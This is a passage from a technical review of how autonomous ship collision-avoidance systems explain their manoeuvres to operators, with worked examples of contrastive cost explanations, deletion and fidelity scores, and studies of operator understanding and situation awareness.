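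Errors can also enter when the program puts a correct inference into words. The paper's sample code for a crossing names the ship approaching from starboard as the one that must give way, but Rule 15 puts that duty on the ship that has the other on its starboard side. One of the paper's sample explanations assigns the duty correctly, but another has a ship give way to a vessel on its port side. If the software made such a mistake only in its text, the vessel could manoeuvre correctly while its explanation to the operator described the opposite.

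### Comparing the manoeuvre with an alternative

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened instead of another, which is often what people want to know when they ask why something happened. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen et al., 2026) generates such explanations from a widely used type of collision-avoidance planner. The planner considers a set of trajectories, each with a fixed change to the ship's course and speed, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that minimizes its cost function.

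The method requires an additive cost, which means that the total for a trajectory is the sum of separate costs with a meaning of their own. The planner has seven, covering collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departure from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed. If S is the traffic situation and f stands for any one of these costs, the total cost of a trajectory T is:

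total(S, T) = Σ f(S, T)

The explanation then takes five steps:

1. The planner chooses trajectory C, which has the lowest total.
2. The software picks an alternative A for comparison. This is either the original route or the cheapest trajectory of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.
3. It collects the costs on which the chosen trajectory does better, D = {f : f(S, C) < f(S, A)}.
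4. From D it selects the cost with the largest difference, f(S, A) − f(S, C).
5. It translates that cost into something a navigator knows and inserts it into a prepared sentence. Collision risk becomes the CPA, and the COLREGs cost becomes a rule number.

The third step always finds at least one lower cost unless the two trajectories tie on every cost, because a sum can be lower only if at least one of its parts is lower.

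Consider a ship that meets another head-on. The figures are invented, and three costs stand in for the seven.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Rule cost | Deviation from route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard (chosen) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Keep course | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Turn to port | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Turning to starboard is better than keeping course by 4.6 on collision risk and 2.0 on rule cost, but worse by 1.2 on deviation. Collision risk improves most, so the explanation gives the closest point of approach (CPA). It might read, "Starboard turn passes ship ahead at 0.6 miles; present course, 0.1 miles."

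When the alternative is a turn to port, the explanation instead cites the rule for head-on encounters. Both turns pass the other ship at a safe distance, so collision risk differs by only 0.1, while the rule cost differs by 3.0. Both explanations are correct, but an operator wondering about a turn to port learns little from the first one. Jose and colleagues picked the alternatives for each situation by hand, so a working system would still need a way to find out which alternative its operator is considering.

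The example also shows that a ship might make the same decision without the cited cost. With no cost for collision risk, turning to starboard would total 1.2 and keeping course 2.0, so the ship would still turn. With no rule cost, the totals would be 1.6 and 5.0, so it would turn in that case too. Either cost is enough to make the ship turn, and the method reports the larger one. An accident investigator who reads "collision risk" in the log therefore cannot infer that the ship would otherwise have held its course.

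The weights that the designers set determine which reason is larger. If they tripled the penalty for breaking the rule, keeping course would incur 6.0, more than the 4.6 difference in collision risk. The ship would make the same turn in the same traffic, but the rule would replace the closest point of approach (CPA) as the stated reason.

The third step also makes the explanation one-sided. It collects only the costs on which the chosen trajectory does better, so the operator never reads that the turn takes the ship off its route. This hardly matters in open water, but if the detour makes a ferry miss its slot at the quay, the operator would want to know before approving it.

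Yoshioka and Hashimoto also subtract one action's score from another's to find the purpose of a turn, using sailing straight on as the alternative. The planner's contrastive explanations have the advantage of being based on the costs it compared to choose its trajectory, although each explanation reports only one of those numbers. In a learned system, the critic's scores only helped to train the network that steers.

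The operator also needs the explanation before the ship turns, but the planner recalculates every five seconds. The software therefore simulates the traffic five seconds ahead, runs the planner again, and repeats this until the first avoiding manoeuvre appears. This worked in the prepared encounters that Jose and colleagues showed to four experienced officers, but the other ships in those encounters kept straight on. Real ships also turn, so a prediction can go out of date before the operator has read it.

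Each trajectory is simple and describes only the next decision, not a long manoeuvre in several stages. For the two-ship route that confused the students in Madsen's simulator, this method would explain the first turn and later the second, but it would not show in advance that both turns are part of one manoeuvre.

### Reasons in free text

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together, and it can write a reason without any of these calculations. It can take a camera image and a list of permitted manoeuvres, choose one, and write a sentence to justify the choice. Christensen and colleagues use such a model to select the cautious fallback manoeuvre they propose, and they have tried the system at sea. The model is attractive because it can respond to things that a planner's cost function leaves out, such as a flag that warns of divers in the water.

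The reason a language model gives for choosing a manoeuvre may not be what caused the choice. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the input and on what it has already written. If it names the manoeuvre first, the reason it then writes cannot have caused the choice and is only a plausible justification. A reason written first can influence the choice, but the choice may not depend on it. For example, the model might describe the divers' flag and still pick the first manoeuvre on the list, as it would have done without the flag.

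Changing the input can expose such a case. Researchers could paint over the flag in the image or reorder the list of manoeuvres. If the choice stays the same without the flag but changes with the order, the flag was not the reason. But one such test doesn't show what will drive the choice for the next image. El-Mihoub and colleagues regard opaque reasoning and heavy computing demands as the main limits on using language models for navigation. Fluent explanations make the opacity easier to overlook, because an operator can't tell from reading one whether the cause it gives is real or invented.

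### What a shipowner can obtain

The methods differ in how much access they need to the software that steers the ship.

| Method | Needs from the system | Computing cost | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model tree | Recorded inputs and commands | About two minutes to build a tree with 50 leaves; runs in real time | Constants, the questions before the leaf, how the thrusters work together |
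| Split critic with attention | A network designed this way from the start | Minimal once the network is trained | The COLREGs; any gap between the critic and the actor |
| Surrogate decision tree with text | Recorded facts and behaviours | 25 seconds to train; milliseconds to predict | Internal states that the vehicle does not report |
| Logic rules | Decisions made by explicit rules | No separate model | The settings behind each fact |
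| Contrastive explanation | Separate costs for every trajectory | Repeated planner runs to look ahead | Lesser reasons and the drawbacks of the manoeuvre |
| Free-text rationale | Camera images and a list of manoeuvres | A run of a large model for every answer | Possibly the actual cause |

A company that buys a closed collision-avoidance system cannot add a split critic or read the planner's costs. It can only record the system's inputs and outputs and train another model to imitate the system. Explanations from that model can be wrong about the original system without anyone noticing. A buyer who wants contrastive explanations should therefore make access to the separate costs a condition of the purchase.

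### The ship that isn't there

Suppose the ship ahead in the invented example does not exist. The radar has picked up a false echo, and the tracking software has listed it as a vessel on an opposite course. The planner receives the same position and speed as it would for a real ship, so the costs in the table do not change. It still chooses the turn to starboard, and the explanation again gives the distances at CPA with and without the turn.

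That explanation accurately describes the planner's reasoning, because the planner did compare those distances and they did favour the turn. A test of faithfulness would therefore find nothing wrong, even though there was nothing for the ship to avoid. The explanation gives the operator precise figures that support approving a needless manoeuvre. In open water the turn wastes a little fuel, but in a narrow channel it could lead towards shallow water. Jose and colleagues left grounding out of their test situations and assumed that the system knew the position of every other vessel perfectly, so their officers never had to judge a faithful explanation based on wrong information about other vessels.

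Failing to detect a vessel is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. If the radar misses a fishing boat to starboard, the planner applies no penalty for approaching it. The explanation that the turn increases the distance to the ship ahead would still be correct, but the turn would also take the vessel towards the boat.

The other methods that start from processed data have the same weakness. The linear model tree would attribute the thrust to the nearest obstacle, the split critic would mark the false ship as dangerous, and the surrogate tree would report that the vessel had found an obstacle. El-Mihoub's program takes its facts from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships broadcast their own positions, so a false broadcast would make it cite a real rule for an encounter that does not exist. A vision-language model uses the camera image and might detect that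 the sea ahead is empty, but it can also describe a ship that isn't there.

An operator could catch the false echo if the display showed which sensors had detected the target. The tracking software holds that information, but none of these explanation methods uses it. The phrase "Radar normal" in the earlier sample message would make matters worse, because a radar that is working normally can still produce a false echo. A ten-word message such as "Turning starboard for ship ahead. Radar only, no camera match" would give the operator something to check. At night or in fog, a missing camera match means much less, so the display would also have to show whether the camera could have detected a ship at that distance.

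## Technical scores and whether they predict usefulness

Developers usually judge an explanation method without waiting for operators to try it. They calculate technical scores from recorded or generated data, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would class as functionally grounded evaluation. A good score can support the claim that an explanation is faithful, and faithfulness is the first step towards a safer voyage. Developers often take a good score as a sign that the explanation is useful too. Several research groups have tested that assumption by collecting technical scores and human responses for the same explanations.

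### What the scores measure

Fidelity is the score for surrogate models. If f is the original system, g is the surrogate and the test contains n situations x, fidelity is the share of situations in which both give the same output:

fidelity = (number of situations where g(x) = f(x)) / n

A surrogate with high fidelity gives the same answers as the original model but may reach them in a different way. Suppose a vessel always slows down before it turns to avoid an obstacle. A surrogate could predict every such turn from the drop in speed and reach 100 per cent fidelity while giving the operator the wrong cause.

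Deletion tests suit explanations that rank the inputs by importance. The tester removes the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on until none is left, and records the system's output each time. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. With d inputs, and with x(k) standing for the situation after the top k inputs have gone, the score is the average output:

deletion score = (1/d) Σ f(x(k)), for k = 1 to d

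A low score is good. An insertion test starts with all inputs missing and restores them in order of importance, so a high average is good. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that tracks how uncertain the model becomes instead of how far its output falls.

Stability means that similar situations get similar explanations. It matters at sea because radar readings jitter, and an unstable explanation could blame one ship for a turn and another ship two seconds later. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure the opposite property, sensitivity:

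sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / (|f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ)

Here φ is the list of importance values, ε is a small change to the inputs, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output to allow for explanations that shift when the decision shifts.

Sparsity is how few inputs an explanation relies on. One version divides the sum of the importance values, ignoring their signs, by the square root of the sum of their squares. With four inputs, the result is 1 if one input has all the importance and 2 if all four share it equally. Counterfactual explanations state what would have to change for the system to decide differently. For these, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) measures sparsity by counting the changed inputs.

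A useless explanation can score very well on stability and sparsity. A display that gives "traffic" as the reason for every turn is perfectly stable and as sparse as possible. The stability score can also penalise a correct explanation. When a ship approaches from just to starboard of the bow, a one-degree change may move the encounter from the head-on rule to the crossing rule. The own ship turns to starboard under both rules, so the system's output hardly changes, but a faithful explanation has to cite a different rule.

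### A deletion test by hand

In a hypothetical example, a network gives a probability of 0.90 that its ship should turn to starboard. It uses four inputs: the predicted CPA, the current distance to the other ship, the other ship's bearing and the wind. Explanation A ranks them in that order, and explanation B ranks them in reverse. The network cannot run with an input missing, so the tester "removes" an input by replacing it with its average value in the training data.

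| Inputs replaced | Output, explanation A | Output, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top one | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Top two | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Top three | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Deletion score | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The output drops sharply as soon as the CPA is removed, so A gets the better score. The last four outputs average 0.30 for A and 0.62 for B.

Suppose the tester replaces inputs with zero instead. A CPA of zero means a collision, so the network's confidence in turning rises. The outputs for A might be 0.98, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.94, an average of 0.96. For B, they might be 0.90, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.94, an average of 0.91. B now has the better score, although neither the network nor the explanations have changed.

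Using the average value can also produce an impossible encounter. If the other ship is one mile away and the average CPA in the training data is two miles, the first replacement for A describes a ship that is one mile away but will never come closer than two. The training data contained no such encounter, so the network's output of 0.50 may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the importance of the CPA.

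### Faults that remain

Tests that remove pixels from images have the same problem. *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that most of them replace important pixels with black or the image's average colour, which introduces error because the model never learned to interpret the replacements. One remedy is to retrain the model after each removal so that it learns to handle missing pixels, but the resulting score then describes the retrained model rather than the one in service.

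Evaluators now mostly test with several kinds of replacement for the removed pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a new method for producing heatmaps, averages its insertion and deletion scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements and adds other tests as a check. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but the altered images are still unlike those the model was trained on.

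The choice of replacement can also favour one method over another. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a method that internally treats missing pixels as black will do better on a test that paints them black. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they replace missing inputs. The version that used zero had the best deletion score, but the score alone cannot show whether its explanations were better or merely suited the test.

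Different scores also favour different methods. M4, a 2023 benchmark that Liedeker and colleagues cite, found that common faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with one another and could rank methods in contradictory orders. In the newer comparison of Shapley values, versions that concentrated importance on a few inputs did better on insertion, stable versions did better on deletion, and no version did best on every score.

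Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the tests measure different things. In the earlier planner example, if the cost for collision risk were removed, the ship would still turn to starboard, but the turn's lead over the present course would shrink from 5.4 cost points to 0.8. A test based on the lead would therefore support an explanation that cites collision risk, while a test that records only the final decision would show that collision risk had no effect.

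A randomisation check avoids the need to choose replacement values. The tester overwrites the network's trained weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this check in 2018 and found that some popular saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered, looked much the same after randomisation. Others passed, including Grad-CAM, a widely used method. The results gave developers a reason to stop using the methods that failed.

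Another approach is to build a test in which researchers know the right answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) creates an artificial environment where the relevant pixels are known and measures how well heatmaps match them. This works only if the model uses those pixels, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy on artificial data does not guarantee that it does. No one has a comparable set of known relevant pixels for a collision-avoidance network trained on real traffic.

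Researchers have also tried using language models as judges. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), models rated the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME explanations. Their ratings had almost no correlation with a deletion-type score (rank correlation −0.13) but a strong one with stability. SHAP generally did better than LIME on both ratings and stability, which may explain part of that link. Across 32 averaged comparisons, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69, so they are a reasonable stand-in for human opinion, though this agreement doesn't show that either set of ratings is correct.

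The problem extends to explanations that language models write about themselves, such as the free-text reason for a ship's fallback manoeuvre. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, found that optimising a model for one faithfulness score did not consistently improve its other faithfulness scores. Nobody can independently observe a model's true reasoning, so the comparison shows how the scores relate but not which one is right.

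*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test closer to what an operator needs. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do in a slightly different case. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. For example, if the explanation for a vessel's turn is a divers' flag, the observer should expect a different choice without the flag. The paper reports that models' self-explanations help with such predictions. However, a model could pass and still give misleading explanations in cases unlike those tested.

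### Thirteen errors on the river

A trial on the water produced a technical score for the surrogate decision tree of Gavriilidis and colleagues. The software it approximates came from SeeByte, which makes autonomy systems for marine vehicles. The researchers interviewed a SeeByte expert about how a vessel chooses its behaviour, then wrote a program that condensed eight data channels into five facts about plan, objectives, progress and obstacles. The tree had to use these facts to predict one of six behaviours: waiting, transit, survey, holding position, transit on a revised plan, or avoiding an obstacle.

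The simulated missions lasted 22.5 minutes on average and produced a record about every 2.7 seconds. Gavriilidis and colleagues repeatedly trained models on some of the records and tested them on the rest. They chose a decision tree with at most 15 leaves, which matched the vessel's behaviour in 89.8 per cent of cases. Its recall, the share of each behaviour's records that it recognised, averaged 85 per cent across behaviours. Common behaviours count for more in overall accuracy than in average recall, so the gap suggests that the tree did worse on the rarer ones.

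The trial used two unmanned surface vessels on the Charles River in Boston. Heron carried out the survey plan, while Philos looked for obstacles and reported them to Heron. The tree trained in simulation then correctly predicted 99 per cent of 1,331 new records.

One per cent of 1,331 is about 13 errors, or 7 to 19 if the 99 per cent is rounded. In the confusion matrix, which sorts predictions by actual behaviour, every error was a mix-up between survey and transit. The tree made no mistakes on the records of obstacle avoidance. This is more reassuring than 13 errors during obstacle encounters, which could mean that the explanation failed whenever the vessel was in danger.

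How reassuring the score is depends on the class balance, the number of records for each behaviour. If only 20 of the 1,331 records came from obstacle avoidance, a tree that misclassified those 20 and no others would still have scored over 98 per cent. If the trials recorded data at the same rate as the simulations, 20 records would cover less than a minute and might all come from one encounter, and the whole trial set would cover about an hour. Successive records are nearly identical, so the tree faced far fewer than 1,331 separate decisions. Gavriilidis and colleagues do not state how many obstacles the vessels met.

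The river trial left out holding position for practical reasons, and the tree had often confused that behaviour with others in simulation. It had also made mistakes when a vessel found an obstacle but managed to continue its task. The rise from 90 to 99 per cent therefore does not mean that the river was easier to explain than the simulator. A fair comparison would use the same mix of behaviours in both settings.

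Even harmless mix-ups matter more when a vessel's behaviour changes, because that is when operators are most likely to ask for a reason. Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute the trial errors to the type-of-progress feature, which did not fully capture the switch between transit and survey. Suppose the vessels changed behaviour 40 times and each of the 13 errors fell at a different change. The tree would then be wrong about a third of the changes, even though it was right 99 per cent of the time. A more useful report would give fidelity separately for each behaviour and for the first few seconds after each change.

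The trial did not measure any operator's understanding. The earlier plan was for the explanation software to run ashore and give operators reasons in real time. The published results consist of the tree's accuracy, some example sentences and an informal evaluation, and a formal study with people remains future work. In the terms used here, the trial was a functionally grounded test with data collected on the water, not a field evaluation of the explanations.

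### Heatmaps and the people who used them

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is an early comparison of scores with human performance in image classification. In it, 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar pictures from the training data. A separate study involved 11 AI experts.

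On everyday images, including some altered to fool the classifier, participants with only the confidence score were right 72.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 76.1 per cent with the similar pictures. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, Grad-CAM users averaged 60.6 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for those without a heatmap. Another group saw heatmaps from software that highlights whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier. These heatmaps could be faithful to the classifier only by chance, yet participants who saw them did about as well as Grad-CAM users in both tasks.

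Nguyen and colleagues then compared team accuracy with three automatic scores. The scores are higher when a heatmap highlights the area inside a box people drew around the object. All three correlated poorly with team accuracy.

However, these scores are a weak test of faithfulness because they are based on the assumption that the classifier uses the object itself. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the snow would get a poor score.

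Colin and colleagues used exactly that kind of classifier in one of three online experiments, which recruited 1,150 people in all. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, each with the model's prediction and, for most groups, a heatmap. After each round, they predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers defined the usefulness of a method after K training images as a ratio:

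utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without

People trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the biased wolf classifier's answers in the last round, compared with 62.9 per cent for people trained without heatmaps. Several methods also helped with a second task, telling two families of leaves apart. None of the methods helped people predict when a stronger network would confuse two species of fox.

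Across methods and tasks, deletion scores were only weakly related to utility. The relationship was, if anything, negative, and the methods that scored best on deletion were often among the least useful. Six methods per task are too few to conclude that faithfulness reduces utility. Baer and colleagues also point out that some methods produced more cluttered heatmaps than others, and clutter alone could have made those methods harder to learn from.

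Colin and colleagues suggest a different reason for the failure with foxes. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output but not which features of those parts it used, and the two species have similar ears and snouts. The same limit would apply to a radar display that highlights an approaching ship. The operator would know which ship influenced the software's output, but not whether the cause was the ship's speed, its course or a wrong classification.

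### Fraud analysts and random reasons

Studies with professionals come from card-payment review, where analysts approve or reject transactions that a model flags as suspicious. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three fraud analysts on past transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the transaction data alone, 51 per cent when they also saw the model's risk score, and 57 to 60 per cent when they saw an explanation as well. The gain from adding an explanation to the data and score was not statistically significant.

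The study compared three explanation methods but did not correlate accuracy with faithfulness. LIME's explanations drew on only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, while those of the other two methods drew on 89 and 107. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case, though a developer might consider that consistency a strength.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and counted the money lost through wrong decisions. They also added two fake explanations, one listing inputs at random and the other citing irrelevant details such as the seconds in a transaction's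 timestamp.

When analysts saw only the risk score, their wrong decisions cost 8.9 per cent of the possible revenue. The cost was 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with genuine explanations, 9.0 per cent with random ones and 9.7 per cent with irrelevant ones. None of the differences between the genuine explanations and the risk score alone was statistically significant. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the random and irrelevant explanations and rated the information as poorer, but their decisions were no worse.

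Faithfulness could still matter despite this result. The analysts may have made up their minds from the transaction data, in which case no property of the explanation could have affected the outcome. There were also only three analysts, and they saw the fake explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who improved a faithfulness score in this setting would have had no reason to expect better decisions.

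Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the link more directly in 2026. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets with the eight versions of Shapley values. All versions used the same charts and layout, which removed the differences in appearance that complicated the heatmap studies. They then tested whether each explanation's technical scores predicted how clear participants found it and how confident they felt, adjusting for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

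Standard scores for faithfulness and sparsity predicted both poorly. No version of the explanations made people more accurate than having none, but explanations consistently made them more confident. All three fraud studies involved staff of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they are not independent of one another. Still, Feedzai has little to gain from finding that explanations don't help.

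Ratings of counterfactual explanations are also hard to predict from technical scores. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 online participants rate 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one of seven technical scores, a measure of how clearly the altered case belonged to its new category, correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.31. For mushrooms, participants preferred explanations that changed few inputs, but for obesity they preferred ones that changed more, so no single target for the number of changes would have suited both. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, and it measured participants' opinions rather than their performance.

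### Setting the correctness in advance

In all these comparisons, a weak correlation may mean that faithfulness does not help people or that the technical score, which is an uncertain estimate of faithfulness, does not measure it. Baer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making explanations whose correctness they knew. They invented a simple classifier for line charts and highlighted the part of each chart that it supposedly used. Four groups of about 50 people saw highlighting that covered 100, 85, 70 and 55 per cent, respectively, of the region the classifier used.

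Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more. The charts had no real-world meaning, so participants could not use common sense to make up for a bad explanation, as they could with pictures of dogs. They predicted less accurately when the explanations were 70 per cent correct than when they were 100 per cent correct, but lowering correctness to 55 per cent made no further difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive.

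Faithfulness therefore does affect understanding, at least when people have only the explanation to rely on. Large errors matter, but the small improvements that method developers compete over may make no difference. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of these successful participants described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Likewise, an operator may correctly anticipate a ship's next turn but be wrong about its cause, and the mistake would show only in an unfamiliar encounter.

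### What a score can rule out

Technical scores are still useful because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. A developer can rerun a fidelity test overnight after each software update and see, for example, that agreement has dropped from 99 to 93 per cent. Repeating a study with people every month is rarely practical. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task costs about $50, but their participants were online workers who earned $1.40 each. Testing with licensed navigators in a bridge simulator costs far more, and there are fewer of them to recruit.

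A score can also expose a false explanation that users would accept, because they cannot see inside the model and a wrong reason may sound more sensible than the right one. Favourable questionnaire answers do not make an explanation valid if it stays the same after someone randomises the network, or if it comes from a surrogate that predicts a turn when the vessel is holding its course. Rejecting such explanations before a trial also saves operators hours of work. A poor deletion score is weaker grounds for rejection, because the problem may lie in the values that replaced the deleted inputs.

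Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, turned this kind of filter into software. Their program learns from examples with faithfulness scores, stability scores and quality labels. When it predicts that an explanation will be poor, it withholds both the explanation and the model's prediction and leaves the decision to a person. On five datasets, it ranked good explanations above bad ones 67 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It beat filters that relied on the model's confidence, which confirms that a confident prediction can come with a bad explanation.

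The design of the test partly explains that success. Stradiotti and colleagues labelled an explanation as poor if it was among the 10 per cent least faithful or least stable, and they gave the program those same two scores. They used simulated judgements to label whether an explanation would seem plausible to a person. They also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations, which provide a more independent test of the filter.

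Such a filter would have to be changed for use on a ship, because the ship's software must still avoid collisions when it has no reliable explanation. The display would keep showing the planned track and withhold only the reason. This would probably happen most often in unusual encounters, since Gjærum's docking tree differed most from the network in runs where the ship hit the quay. Operators would most want an explanation in those encounters, so the display should show a phrase such as "no reliable reason", because a blank space could suggest that nothing needed explaining.

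## Do explanations improve situation awareness?

After reading a message such as "Turning starboard for ship ahead", an operator should know something that the planned track alone did not show. Gaining this knowledge is the third step from a good explanation to a safer voyage. Researchers can calculate fidelity and deletion scores from recorded data, but they have to find out what the operator knows, usually by stopping a simulator and asking.

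### Stopping the simulator

Endsley introduced this method in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher writes questions about facts that matter to the task, covering all three levels of situation awareness. The simulation freezes at a moment the participant cannot predict, and the screen goes blank. The participant answers from memory, the researcher scores each answer against the state of the simulation when it froze, and the run continues. On a ship, a level 1 question might ask where the nearest vessel is, a level 2 question might ask which ship must give way, and a level 3 question might ask on which side the two will pass.

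*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) had 66 people work with two unmanned ground vehicles in a driving simulator. The study paused each of two runs five times to ask about perception, comprehension and projection.

Asking people how aware they felt is easier, but it can miss large differences. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) used both approaches with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between conditions, but their average scores on SAGAT's projection questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

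SAGAT also has weaknesses. It tests memory, so it penalises an operator who doesn't memorise a ship's speed but knows where to find it on the display. Participants also learn what kind of question to expect and may start watching for the answers. Above all, the result depends on the questions. If they are about the system's reasons, a display that shows those reasons has a built-in advantage, even if the operator understands the traffic no better.

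Workload also matters, because an explanation could improve awareness but exhaust the person reading it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration on 100-point scales, and the overall score is the average of the six. Because they fill it in after a session, their ratings may not reflect a brief period of high workload. The average can also hide opposite changes. If a display raised mental demand by 12 points and lowered frustration by 12, the overall score would not change.

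To catch peaks in workload, Vogl and colleagues also asked the aviators to rate it from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, though answering added a task. Without requiring any answers, a chest strap recorded their heartbeats and a camera measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupils also narrow in bright light, so a bright explanation panel could make a hard task look easy. To allow for this, Vogl and colleagues recorded resting values with and without the panel. They also had the aviators go without caffeine for 16 hours.

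### Better understanding, at a price in seconds

Early studies of transparency rarely measured situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, found five studies that varied how much an autonomous system revealed about itself, only one of which measured situation awareness. In that study, awareness improved when the display added the system's reasoning and the outcomes it predicted, but not when it also added how uncertain the system was.

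Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The overall trend favoured transparency, but results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers prepared 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and varied transparency over four levels, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

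Greater transparency improved situation awareness and did not increase mental workload. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness and increased workload. This makes the workload result for transparency more credible, because it shows that the measure was sensitive enough to detect a large increase caused by the display, although 34 people might be too few to reveal a small one.

Situation awareness improved, but navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, lists an effect on task performance among its findings. For displays that showed the reasoning, that effect was a delay, though a reader could easily mistake it for a gain. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care in time-critical uses. The delay may help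 explain why workload didn't rise, since people who can take a few more seconds don't have to work harder. With a fixed deadline, they would have to read faster or skip something.

Complex traffic normally reduced navigators' level 2 awareness (understanding), but not when the display was transparent enough. This is a good argument for showing the system's reasons when several ships are involved. However, the navigators gained a better understanding of the system's reasoning, which the more transparent displays showed them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. This helps an operator who has to predict the software, but it isn't the same as understanding what is around the ship. For example, an operator could explain exactly why the system is turning and still not know about a boat that the radar has missed.

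### The layers navigators prefer

Madsen and colleagues also used SAGAT, in simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. Their transparency layers were labels, diagrams and simulations that each showed a different aspect of the encounter. The layers participants preferred supported level 3 (projection), which matches the earlier students' wish for a fast-forward.

In this work, awareness did not rise at every level, and some participants drifted towards passive decision-making. A short summary can easily omit both points. The slides of a talk, Madsen (2024), *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, list better performance with transparency layers, improved awareness at level 3, and the system's projection as the most important element. These may all be true, but a shipping company that saw only the slides would not learn about the passivity.

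The preference and the passivity may have the same cause. A simulation that plays the traffic forward does the projection for the navigator. Level 3 scores should then rise because the navigator has just watched the answer, but the navigator also gets less practice at working it out from courses and speeds. If so, a high score partly reflects the system's projection and would fall whenever that projection was wrong. Madsen and colleagues did not report a test of this idea. A simple test would be to have another ship turn unexpectedly after the fast-forward and measure how soon the navigator notices.

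How the display phrases its information may also matter. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. For a ship, that would favour "ship ahead on opposite course" over "approve starboard turn", since the first leaves some of the judgement to the navigator.

### Four officers and a radio call

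Jose and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, with four officers who held or had held management-level certificates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The officers watched four videos of encounters on a ferry route in calm weather: one ship ahead, one ship crossing, two ships ahead, and two ships crossing, only one of which had to give way. The screen showed the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and an alternative, and gave a reason for preferring the proposal to each of the other two. The officers then wrote down whether they would accept the proposal.

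| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships crossing | 3 | 1 |

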